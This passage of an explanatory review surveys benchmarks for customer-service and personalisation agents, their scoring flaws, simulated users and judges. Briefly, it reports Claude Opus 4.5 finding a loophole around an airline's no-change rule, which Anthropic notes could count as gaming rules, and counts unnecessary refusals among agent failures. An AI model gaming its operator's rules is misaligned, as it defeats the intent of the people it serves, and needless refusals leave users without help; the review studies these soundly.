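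Yao and colleagues also examined 36 retail conversations in which GPT-4o had failed. In about 55%, it gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it made the wrong decision, usually because it misunderstood the rules. In the remaining 19%, it dealt with only part of the request. One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter, and GPT-4o failed to find the only match in the inventory.

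Better questions would not have helped with the lamp, because the agent already knew what the customer wanted, but they might have helped in another case, where a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". Under the company rules, the agent can use the exchange tool only once per order and must first collect every item into a list. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, so it could not exchange the other. It should have asked for the full list first, but it could have learned that this question was important only from the rules. An agent can't practise this in Twenty Questions, where a question is useful only for how much it reveals about the secret word.

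### When the customer also has to act

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. In technical support, the customer often has to do something the representative can't do for them, such as restart a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added tasks of this kind for a simulated phone company. The agent has 13 tools for the company's system. The simulated customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it.

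Suppose a customer says that mobile data isn't working. The agent can check the customer's line and switch on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can see the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent has to work out which checks are needed, explain them and interpret what the customer reports. Some simulated customers are comfortable using a phone, while others have instructions to act as if they have little technical knowledge.

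Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults. Each fault has one function that creates it, such as switching airplane mode on, one that fixes it, and one that checks whether the phone works again. A program combined the faults into 2,285 tasks, and the researchers chose a balanced set of 114. The program also confirmed that the fixes solve each task and that the problem remains until the agent and customer have made them all.

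These tasks resemble the diagnosis conversation, because the agent again has to find hidden faults by asking questions. But here the faults are part of a simulated phone's state. The simulated customer reports what the phone's screen shows, so the customer doesn't need to know the solution and has less opportunity to give it away. Naming the fault isn't enough to pass, because the final check tests whether the phone works. As in τ-bench, an agent could in principle pass despite breaking the company's rules, in this case by ignoring its troubleshooting procedure.

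Tying the simulated customer to a simulated phone also made the customer more reliable. Barres and colleagues found that the customer made errors in 16% of phone-company conversations, compared with 40% in the original retail tasks. They classed the errors as critical in 6% of the phone-company conversations and 12% of the retail ones.

The researchers also tested the agent without a customer, giving it all the tools, including those for the phone. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher. The faults were the same, so the gap reflects the difficulty of guiding another person. Playing Twenty Questions gives an agent little practice at that kind of guidance.

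### Finding the rules before following them

Real companies seldom put all their rules into one short document, so *τ-Knowledge*, by Shi and colleagues, extends the same family of tests to a simulated bank whose products, procedures and tools are spread over 698 documents totalling nearly 195,000 tokens. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires between nine and ten tool calls and information from about 19 documents.

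In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The agent has to cancel the card instead because of the rules for that card and its transaction history, so an agent that only froze it as asked would fail.

A customer's circumstances can also change during the conversation. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the agent freezes three debit cards, and the customer then mentions having found one in a jacket pocket. Explicit rules control when the simulated customer reveals this, and a language model generates the rest of the conversation.

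The best agent in the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks in March 2026. No agent completed more than 13.4% of the tasks on all four attempts. Searching for documents was only part of the problem, because even when the researchers gave agents the necessary documents at the start, the best one, which used Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 39.7% of the tasks. The agents also had trouble combining rules from several documents and keeping track of changes to the customer's accounts.

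One weakness that Shi and colleagues describe is closer to what Twenty Questions trains. When a customer's request was unclear, some models settled on an early guess or searched without focus instead of asking for clarification. This made them slower as well as less accurate. GPT-5.2 with command-line search performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but took roughly nine times as long to finish a task. The success rate doesn't include this delay, though a customer would notice it.

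| Test | Tasks | Agent's tools | Can the customer act? | Company rules | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis conversation | 200 | None | Only in words | None | The simulated customer's verdict |
| τ-bench, retail | 115 | 15 | No | In the agent's instructions | Final database and required facts |
| τ²-bench, phone company | 114 | 13 | Yes, on a simulated phone | In the agent's instructions | Whether the phone and account are in the right state |
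| τ-Knowledge, bank | 97 | 14, plus 51 to discover | Yes, in some tasks | Spread over 698 documents | Final database |

A further extension, *τ-Voice* (2026), moves this kind of test from text to spoken conversation.

### Two tests from other companies

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of services. The test, from the bank Capital One, has 76 tools and 25 settings. In 11 settings, the agent handles a single service, such as flights, hotels or kayak rental. The other 14 combine several services, so a customer might need a flight, a hotel and a restaurant that fit together.

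The scoring is stricter than τ-bench's about which tool calls an agent must make, but looser about extra ones. To pass, an agent must make every call in a reference solution, with the right details, and get exactly the same results, so an agent that reaches a good outcome by a different route can fail. But the formula counts only missing calls, so an agent can pass even if it makes an extra call that books something the customer didn't want. In τ-bench, that booking would change the final database and the agent would fail.

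Winata and colleagues also had a language model rate each conversation for helpfulness and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.98 and 4.97, yet it passed only 50.7% of tasks in at least one of three attempts and 34.5% in all three. GPT-5.4-nano passed only 7.2% of tasks in all three attempts and still scored 4.74 for coherence. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that the agent did what the customer needed. Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B had the best pass rates, 61.3% and 41.1%, but another Gemma model played the customer for all the agents, which might have helped an agent from the same family.

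*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), from the software company Salesforce, has 19 kinds of sales and customer-service task, for both business customers and consumers. Leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks when the first message contained everything they needed, but on only about 35% when they had to gather the details over several turns. This comparison isolates the effect of having to ask for information. *CRMArena-Pro* also tests whether agents refuse to disclose confidential information. Agents almost never refused unless their instructions told them to, and such instructions often made them worse at their other tasks.

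### Tasks that no agent can reliably pass

Flaws in the tasks cause some of the failures in these tests. When Yao and colleagues first examined 40 failed retail conversations, they traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, and corrected those instructions. Other researchers have since revised τ-bench, including Cuadron and colleagues in 2025.

While preparing a Japanese version of the tests, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026, *J-tau*) found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid, either because no agent could solve them or because the correct answer depended on chance. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which to use, so the agent had to guess which one matched the reference solution. Yano and colleagues repaired such tasks, for example by adding the missing information to the customer's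 instructions.

These faults limit the scores that agents can reach. On six airline tasks that the researchers repaired, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27.8% of the time in the English original and 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, it succeeded 95.1% of the time in English. Broken tasks therefore caused much of the model's shortfall from a perfect airline score.

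A valid task can also have a correct solution that its designers didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes an airline task in τ²-bench in which a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets, so the expected outcome was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules allowed the customer to upgrade to a better cabin and then change the booking. The scoring program recorded a failure because the final database didn't match the expected one.

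Whether the agent was right depends on what the airline intended. A manager might welcome the solution or see it as a loophole to close. Anthropic notes that finding clever ways around intended limits could, in other contexts, count as gaming the rules. Comparing databases can't settle whether the agent was right, because it shows only that the agent departed from the expected outcome.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

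Other errors let agents pass when they should fail. In some airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. GPT-4o passed 35.2% in the original study.

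Tests need tasks of this kind because a representative who grants every request would be a liability. But the final database is the same whether the agent explains a refusal well or says nothing, so a test also has to check what the agent said or did during the conversation. τ²-bench can check, for example, whether particular actions took place and whether the conversation meets a condition written in plain language, though each task uses only some of these checks. Researchers can also run an agent that does nothing and report its score as a baseline, which would show how much of another agent's score requires any skill.

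### Failures missing from the average

Yano and colleagues found a different fault in how τ-bench calculates its averages. When an agent produced an empty reply or a tool call too badly formed for the software to read, τ-bench treated it as a technical breakdown. It retried up to three times and, if the problem persisted, left the attempt out of the average. These failures are usually the agent's own mistakes and would affect a real customer, so the average should include them.

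Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 36 succeed, 4 fail in the ordinary way and 60 end in unreadable output. Its true success rate is 36%. If the program drops the 60 unreadable attempts, the agent scores 36 out of 40, or 90%.

The effect on one small model was almost as large as in this example. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with empty replies, yet it scored 93.3%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. When Yano and colleagues counted empty and malformed output as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

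| Model | Airline, original count | Airline, corrected | Retail, original count | Retail, corrected | Phone company, original count | Phone company, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 81.3% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3% | 74.0% | 86.7% | 72.2% | 96.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3% | 28.7% | 85.3% | 50.9% | 98.7% | 52.0% |

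The correction makes little difference to large models, which rarely produce unreadable output, but it matters a great deal for small ones such as the agents trained on Twenty Questions, which have at most 4 billion parameters. Testing these agents on τ-bench with the original counting method could make a tendency to break off look like skill. Training could also appear to help or harm an agent just by changing how often it produces empty replies.

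### Mistakes by the simulated customer and the judge

The simulated customer can also cause a failure. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the causes of failed conversations in the Japanese version. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 retail attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 23 of these failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself. A strong agent's retail score may therefore depend as much on the customer's mistakes as on the agent's own. The customer probably causes a smaller share of failures in English, because the model playing it followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

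Yao and colleagues suggested that language models could check whether agents follow particular rules, which would catch faults that a comparison of databases misses. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such judges can be trusted. Language models looked for errors at each step of τ-bench retail conversations and some data-analysis tasks, and three experienced data scientists then reviewed the errors the models had flagged.

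The best judge located the error correctly in about 88% of cases, but both located and explained it correctly in only about 65%. The reviewers looked only at conversations in which a judge had flagged something, so the figures don't show how many errors the judges missed. Human review is more trustworthy, but checking the flagged errors in one retail conversation took about 20 minutes. At that rate, checking a single attempt at each of the 115 retail tasks would take more than 38 hours.

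### Scores in late 2026

Strong models now complete nearly all of the phone-company tasks. In mid-2025, according to Barres and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of them, o4-mini 42% and GPT-4.1 34%. By October 2026, with failures counted correctly, Qwen3.5-397B had reached 98.5% and GLM-5.2 98.2% in English. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different models to play the customer, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

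The other two sections leave somewhat more room for improvement. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 shared the highest corrected English score for the airline, 87.3%, and Qwen3.5-397B had the highest for retail, 88.9%. Yano and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only in Japanese, on the repaired tasks. It scored 90.7% for the airline, 84.5% for retail and 99.4% for the phone company.

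Differences of a few points between strong models now mean little on these tests. Claude Fable 5's retail score, for example, had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs, more than its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. The banking test in *τ-Knowledge* was much harder when it appeared in March 2026, and models also scored well below the maximum on T1-Bench.

The older tests are still difficult for small models. Qwen3.5-4B, which is newer than the models trained on Twenty Questions and about as large as the bigger of them, completed 28.7% of the airline tasks and about half of the retail and phone-company tasks. These tests could therefore show whether training on Twenty Questions helps a small agent work with records, rules and tools. Auzina and colleagues tested their agents only on the diagnosis conversation, which requires none of these.

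## What personalisation tests measure

Personalisation tests cover several different skills, so an agent can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Four abilities

Suppose a woman tells an agent to book dinner for Friday. The agent may have to ask how many people are coming, because it can't tell from what it knows about her. It may have to remember that she said in March she had become vegetarian. It may have to infer from her past bookings that she likes to eat early, although she has never said so. Then it has to use all of this to reserve the right table.

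The test that Auzina and colleagues used mainly measures the agent's ability to ask questions. The agent has no earlier conversations or past user behaviour to draw on, and its only action is to write advice. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject slightly differently, into modelling the user, memory, planning and action. It treats asking questions as a way of modelling the user, and notes that most existing methods address only some of the four parts.

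### Asking for preferences

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find out about people before answering their requests, which ranged from book recommendations to preparing for a job interview. A second model played the user by following a persona, a description of an invented person. GPT-4 read the same persona and wrote a reference answer, while the model being trained saw only the request.

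In each round of training, the agent held ten conversations of up to three questions for each pairing of a request and a persona. A program kept the conversation that made the reference answer most probable under the original, untrained model. The agent then learned to imitate its questions from that conversation. This scoring resembles the belief-change reward, but it was applied to whole conversations instead of single turns, and the target was a paragraph of advice rather than one word.

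The test used 50 new requests and 10 new personas. GPT-4 read the persona and chose between an answer from the trained agent and one from the original model. It chose the trained agent's answer 72% of the time after the agent had completed two rounds of training. This fell to 65% when a different model played the user, and the best result with a third model as the user was 62%.

To check whether the agent was learning about the particular user, Andukuri and colleagues also had the simulated user answer according to the wrong persona and measured the probability of the reference answer again. The probability still rose over the rounds of training, though it stayed much lower than with the right persona. Part of the improvement therefore came from information that would help with almost any user.

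Asking better questions improved the final answers little unless the model was also trained to use the replies. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained agent's conversations, GPT-4 preferred them at most 57% of the time, and only 50% after the third round. Training the agent directly on GPT-4's reference answers did not work either. GPT-4 had seen the whole persona when it wrote those answers, so the agent began to include personal details that the user had never mentioned.

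### The version rebuilt for the guessing-game study

Auzina and colleagues generated 1,000 test cases with new personas and preferences. They also fixed a bug in the original code that leaked context into the conversation histories, and improved how the program parses the judge's scores.

Each case starts with an ambiguous request. The agent must ask exactly three questions, one per turn. Its instructions require open-ended questions about the user's preferences, each on a different aspect of the request. The agent then writes an answer of 100 to 150 words, and a judge rates the answer from 1 to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 are for generic or irrelevant answers, 4 to 6 for somewhat relevant ones, 7 to 9 for well-tailored ones, and 10 for those that address the user's specific needs perfectly.

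DeepSeek-V3.2 plays both the user and the judge, so any peculiarity in how it reads a persona affects both the user's replies and the judge's ratings. This doesn't obviously favour one trained agent over another, since they all face the same model, but an agent that repeats the simulated user's phrases may do well simply because the judge would have picked out the same details.

The paper is also unclear about whether the judge sees reference answers. According to its description of the test, the judge has access to them, and the appendix includes a prompt for generating them. But the printed rating prompt has places only for the persona, the request and the agent's answer. Comparing an answer with a reference is a different task from deciding how well it suits a persona, and the paper doesn't specify which task produced the published scores.

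The printed prompt doesn't include the conversation either, so the judge can't tell whether the agent learned a detail by asking, guessed it or made it up.

### A budget for a taxidermist

In one case, the user wants help with a budget that suits his financial goals. His persona is Keshav, a taxidermist who lives above his workshop in Mumbai. He is estranged from his family and confides only in a one-eyed stray cat. He also secretly investigates old crimes and records what he overhears in a ledger kept inside a sewing mannequin. The persona includes nothing about his income, his spending or what he is saving for.

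The 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the belief-change reward asked three practical questions.

| Question | What Keshav revealed | What the answer used |
|---|---|---|
| His monthly income and expenses | Irregular income from commissions; spending on materials, rent and the cat | Advice to track materials and rent, and to put part of each commission into an emergency fund |
| His financial goals for the next year or two | Better security for the workshop, perhaps a new ledger, and being left alone | Possibly the suggestion of a physical ledger, but no plan to save for security |
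| How much he could save each month | Perhaps a few thousand rupees after a good month | Nothing; the agent recommended saving 10% to 15% of his income |

The answer is sensible and fits someone with irregular earnings. It could have been more personal, because the agent had asked for a goal and an amount and then used neither.

The StarPO agent, which had trained on the same game without the belief-change reward, still asked questions as if it were playing the game. It asked whether the goal was long-term or short-term, whether it was related to retirement, and whether it was related to insurance. Keshav replied that he wanted a quiet life and a buffer against the unexpected. The agent never found out what he earned. It told him to avoid bank accounts and budgeting apps for privacy, and to keep his savings in a safe or with someone he trusted. This suits Keshav's secretive character, but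 it may be poor financial advice, and his persona doesn't include anyone he trusts.

The agent trained only by imitation used its second and third questions to ask whether Keshav wanted to stay in his flat. Its answer referred to his preference for cash and his irregular income, neither of which he had mentioned. A judge that isn't given the conversation can't penalise the agent for making these details up.

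Keshav's persona contains no financial goal, so the simulated user made up a different one for each of the three agents. He wanted better workshop security in one conversation, a financial buffer in another, and enough money to disappear in the third. The judge then rates the budget against the persona, which omits most of what a budget depends on but includes a ledger, a workshop and a taste for secrecy. All three answers suggest keeping a ledger, which a judge could easily count as a personal touch even though Keshav's existing ledger is for unsolved crimes.

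### Remembering what a user has said

Memory tests give the agent a long record of earlier conversations. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced the best-known example, PersonaMem, which has 20 personas, more than 180 conversation histories and about 6,000 queries of seven types. Some queries only require the agent to recall a fact that the user once shared, while others require it to recognise the user's latest preference after an event has changed an earlier one.

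A new version, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), has over 1,000 personas and more than 300 kinds of task. It concentrates on preferences that users reveal indirectly while getting help with something else, so it tests inference as well as memory. *DynamicMem* (2026) extends the history to an average of more than 2 million tokens per user. It tests the agent at several points as the history grows from 3 months to 15. If a user changes their workout routine between two tests, an agent that still gives the old routine earns no credit. *DynamicMem* also measures separately whether the agent knows the user's current situation and whether it can use that knowledge to help.

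For *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) used the kind of records a phone collects instead of conversations with an assistant. They invented 100 people based on demographic profiles that reflect the US population, and had a model answer more than 100 interview questions as each person. They drew 10,088 facts about these people from the answers and hid them in simulated text messages and calendar entries. For example, the records might include pharmacy visits and co-payments but never name the illness. Another model checked that each fact could be inferred from the records but was never stated outright.

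The test has 4,810 cases of five types. The easiest require one fact from one app, and others require the agent to combine information from both apps, notice that a plan has changed or identify a broader pattern in someone's life. In the last type, the user makes a request that conflicts with their circumstances. For example, one user who feels fine asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. The agent has to work out from the records why this might be dangerous, then decide whether to comply, warn, ask for more information, suggest an alternative or refuse.

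| Type of case | Claude Sonnet 4.6, average score | Claude Sonnet 4.6, full marks in all three runs | GPT-5.4-mini, average score | GPT-5.4-mini, full marks in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact from one app | 94.8% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 50.9% |
| Fact from both apps | 86.0% | 59.1% | 66.2% | 22.2% |
| Change over time | 72.9% | 30.8% | 49.1% | 2.6% |
| Broader pattern | 74.5% | 32.4% | 54.8% | 3.4% |
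| Conflicting request | 64.2% | 4.8% | 46.1% | 0.9% |

Brown and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of score to unreliability, but the judge's use of partial credit probably explains some of it too. An answer that is incomplete in the same way every time raises the average but never gets full marks.

Incomplete answers were the main problem. In cases about a change over time, 81% of failed answers left out a required fact about the current situation, while 10% got the current situation wrong. One question was about the current plan for a family's house. The model correctly answered that the house was still suitable now that it had a rail and grab bars, which might have satisfied the person asking, but it lost marks for leaving out two of the reasons.

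Finding the evidence was less of a problem. Adding more irrelevant messages made no significant difference to scores on the three harder types of case, and neither did adding misleading messages about other people. Among conflicting requests, 38% of failures came from not recognising the constraint, 14% were unnecessary refusals and 9% were unsafe actions.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

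People rarely write down that they prefer driving to cycling, but their past searches for directions may show it. In *AdaptArena*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn from this kind of evidence. They invented ten users with twelve preferences each, and had a model browse a shop, a discussion forum and a map service as each user would. They then gave other agents new tasks that depended on these preferences without stating them, such as finding out how long a journey would take.

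The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro, completed 15.6% of the 480 tasks. Without any browsing history, the same model completed 7.7%. It completed most of the tasks once it knew what the user wanted: 68.3% when Shin and colleagues gave it the user's full list of preferences, and 82.9% when they told it which preference mattered.

Two human annotators looked at 60 browsing records and identified the preference correctly 86% of the time on average, so most of the evidence was clear enough for people. The agents first had to find the right record among a user's twelve, so their results aren't directly comparable. But their search found a record of the relevant preference in about 72% of tasks, so most of the loss in performance came after the search. For every agent, a small model, GPT-5 nano, had to infer the preference from the screenshots, so the low scores may partly reflect this choice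 of model rather than the limits of the larger models.

Agents often failed even when they correctly inferred the user's preference. When its behaviour matched that preference, Gemini 3 Pro completed only 47% of tasks. Some runs failed because the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated the same steps or didn't stop when it had the answer.

### Acting for a particular person

An agent can also know something about a user and fail to recognise when it is relevant. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes spicy food but has just had a wisdom tooth out. The agent remembers the extraction when asked about it, but still orders something spicy when the user asks it to order dinner.

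The test has 6,962 tasks in areas such as shopping, travel and health. Relevant evidence appears only about once in every 100 turns of the user's history. GPT-5.1 scored 69.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9%. Running DeepSeek-V3.2 inside a general-purpose agent, such as Claude Code, lowered its overall score to about 63% or less. Its score rose to 81.9% with a procedure that searched the history for several kinds of preference and turned them into a plan before acting. The model used the evidence much better when it was made to look for connections between the history and the task.

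*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of acting for a particular user. It tests seven agents on 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery, and each agent receives a record of 3,051 things Jordan has done. The agent can also send Jordan a question at any time. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

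Every request leaves out details that the agent needs. If Jordan wants a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in past bookings, but it has to ask about the time and the number of guests. Ning and colleagues labelled each missing detail by whether the agent could find it in the user's history or had to ask the user. For the details it had to ask about, they tried to choose values that differed from the app's default settings, so that an agent would seldom succeed by accepting the defaults.

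The judge scores the action and the personal details separately. Booking any table completes the action, but the task succeeds only if the restaurant, time and number of guests are all correct. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the action requirements and 69.4% of the personal detail requirements, but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. Across the seven agents, action scores ranged from 77.5% to 91.6%, and full success from 26.2% to 47.7%.

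Agents had the most trouble with details that only the user could supply. Claude Opus 5 got 76.3% of the details in the history right, but 51.3% of the ones it needed to ask about. Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it, while others didn't notice. In one task, an agent had to book a return flight and left the app's default dates in place.

An agent that had learned to ask good questions in a guessing game might still fail here. In Twenty Questions, asking is the only way to make progress, so the agent never has to notice that it should ask. It doesn't have to notice this in the rebuilt STaR-GATE either, because it must ask three questions whatever the request.

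### Asking too little and asking too much

Ning and colleagues score an agent's questions on recall and precision. Some of the details an agent needs can only come from the user. Recall is the share of these details that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of the agent's requests for information that obtain a new one. If the agent asks Jordan for the name of the usual restaurant and the time, but not the number of guests, its recall is 50% because it asked about one of the two necessary details. Its precision is also 50% because one of its two requests was unnecessary.

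By default, the agents asked far too little. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the agents sent between 0.08 and 0.35 messages per task. The highest recall was about 44%. Precision ranged from 60% to 77%, so many of the requests they did make were unnecessary.

Ning and colleagues then made two of the agents look for missing information and ask about it before starting the task.

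| Agent | Asks before starting? | Full success | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Both agents succeeded more often, but they also bothered the user more. More than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests were now unnecessary. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on the task. Most people would accept one to avoid a flight on the wrong day, but not to choose between two similar taxis. The success rate counts both mistakes equally, and neither recall nor precision accounts for how serious each one is.

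More information about the user doesn't remove the trade-off. When Ning and colleagues gave the agents more of Jordan's history, the agents asked fewer unnecessary questions but didn't get better at asking the necessary ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full history. It sometimes considered asking but concluded that Jordan's past behaviour was enough to go on.

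The rebuilt STaR-GATE can't measure any of this because it fixes the number of questions. An agent loses nothing by asking a question and then not using the answer, as the agent advising Keshav did when it asked how much he could save. It also gains nothing by recognising that it already knows enough.

### Whether the judge rewards what people want

When a user asks for advice, the score depends on the judge's opinion of what suits that user, because the answer has no detail to check, unlike a booking that must be for four people. There are several reasons to doubt that this opinion matches what the user would want.

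One problem is that the simulated users are too colourful. In both the original STaR-GATE and the rebuilt version, the prompt for generating personas calls for someone who could be a character in a story with a complex plot. One of the original personas is Zara, an astrophysicist in the Andes who receives mysterious letters and finds sailing calming. When Zara wants help preparing for an interview, GPT-4's reference answer compares unexpected interview questions to the letters and recommends a routine that relaxes her the way sailing does. A real applicant might find this strange. The prompt for reference answers includes a warning against irrelevant details, but a vivid persona contains many details that are irrelevant to the request.

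Inferring facts about users is also harder from real conversations than from synthetic ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) collected 550 conversations from 50 real users of language models. A model listed facts about each user, and human raters checked the lists. The share of problematic facts was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. A common mistake was to conclude too much from one request, for example that someone who wanted a single translation was learning French. The model also treated a fictional cover letter as evidence of the user's own career.

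Zhang and colleagues then tested whether using such facts improved the answers. Human raters judged the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. Language models used as judges scored the personalised answers too highly, and their scores matched human preferences poorly. Models also labelled 20% to 40% more facts as relevant to a request than people did. A model judge might therefore reward an answer for including irrelevant personal facts, such as mentioning the user's cat in reply to a request for a budget.

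*APM* (2026) tests more directly whether judges reward the appearance of personalisation. The researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them. Judges still gave its answers higher personalisation scores. A 27-billion-parameter model also scored 16% to 30% higher than one with 0.8 billion parameters, although neither knew anything about the user. The judges were partly rewarding better writing or better general advice.

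Training can change how an agent writes as well as what it asks. An agent that writes clearer advice may earn a higher personalisation score without having learned more about the user. In the guessing-game study, the agent trained with the belief-change reward outscored the StarPO agent on the rebuilt test, but a single rating of the final answer can't show whether it learned more about the user or wrote clearer advice.

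*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study with real users, gives another reason for caution. It examined a system that writes personalised research reports. Four model judges received the same material as the users, along with examples, and predicted whether each user would like a particular part of the output. None did significantly better than always giving the more common answer.

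### The evidence that judges can be trusted

Developers of personalisation tests often check their judges against human raters, and many report close agreement. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine people compared pairs of answers and chose the more personalised and useful one. They made 419 choices in all, and the model judge agreed with the majority in 90% of cases. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the judge favoured the same answer as human raters in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs.

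Both results are weaker evidence about users than they appear. The nine raters were computer science graduate students who read someone else's profile. Their agreement with the judge shows that people and models interpret a profile in similar ways, but the person described might disagree with all of them. The answers in each *Personalized RewardBench* pair were also easy to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the better answers an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12. The raters and the judge also had a list of what each user wanted, which makes the task much easier.

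*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports checks on open-ended answers, which are closer to the advice in STaR-GATE. Two people scored 20 answers and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's scores also correlated significantly with human scores on 100 answers and with another model's scores on 2,000. A statistically significant correlation can still be too weak for ranking two similar agents, and agreement between two models may only mean that they favour the same kinds of answers.

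The evidence is better for tests with specific requirements. In 100 attempts, Ning and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual requirements and on 97% of decisions about whether the whole task had succeeded. The simulated Jordan gave accurate answers, without volunteering extra information, 96.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was used for Jordan, the judge and one of the agents, but the results were consistent when Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it as judge. For P-ContextBench, three annotators agreed with the judge in over 95% of 300 cases. Shin and colleagues found kappas of 0.80 and 0.87 between their judge and two annotators.

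These findings are compatible with the poor results from Zhang and colleagues and from the study of research reports. A model can reliably check whether an agent booked the right restaurant, or whether an answer contains the facts on a list. It is much worse at predicting whether someone will be happier with a personalised answer than with a plain one. The 1-to-10 rating in the rebuilt STaR-GATE relies on this second kind of judgement, and Auzina and colleagues do not describe comparing it with human ratings.

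Human ratings are also imperfect. When Zhang and colleagues had three people check the facts about users, the raters agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31. The raters also weren't the users whose conversations they read. The most direct evidence would come from people making their own requests, answering the agent's questions and rating the advice they receive.

An easier check would be for Auzina and colleagues to have the judge rate each answer against another person's persona, which would show whether the ratings depend on the user at all. If Keshav's budget scored almost as well for an astrophysicist in the Andes, the rating would mostly reflect the general quality of the advice. Shin and colleagues ran a similar test by giving agents the browsing history of a user with contrasting preferences. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 15.6% to 7.5%, about the same as with no history.

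## Results for agents trained on a guessing game

Auzina and colleagues gave the agents trained on Twenty Questions no further training and tested them on longer games, two other games with a hidden answer, and the simulated customer-service and personalisation tasks. At each model size, they compared CIA with both the StarPO agent and the agent trained only by imitation. CIA scored higher than StarPO on every task.

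For the new tasks, Auzina and colleagues show absolute scores only as bars in charts, but they print CIA's leads over StarPO as numbers.

| Task | CIA's lead over StarPO, 1.7B | CIA's lead over StarPO, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, 20 turns | 8.3 points | 9.4 or 11.3 points |
| Twenty Questions, 50 turns | Chart only | 22 to 26 points |
| Guess My City | 3.6 points | 12.6 points |
| Murder Mystery | 24.5 points | 28.5 points |
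| Customer service | 5.06 points | 11.13 points |
| Personalisation | Up to 15% | Up to 15% |

The leads don't shrink steadily as the tasks get further from the training game. Points on different tasks aren't directly comparable, though, because a random guess succeeds far more often with five murder suspects than with thousands of nouns.

### Longer games and other simulated users

Of these tests, longer games of Twenty Questions are the most similar to the training. On their project page, Auzina and colleagues report how much each agent's success rate rose between turn 20 and turn 50. These increases put the 4B CIA agent at about 60% by turn 50 and the StarPO agent at about 37%. The paper describes CIA's 26-point increase as its lead over StarPO at turn 50, but the increases imply a lead of 22 to 24 points, which is still large. Of the games still unsolved at turn 20, CIA won about 40%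 in the next 30 turns and StarPO about 17%.

CIA's questions therefore remain useful after turn 20. But the judge still ends the game whenever the agent mentions the secret word, so an agent that names three candidates per turn can try 90 more words in 30 extra turns.

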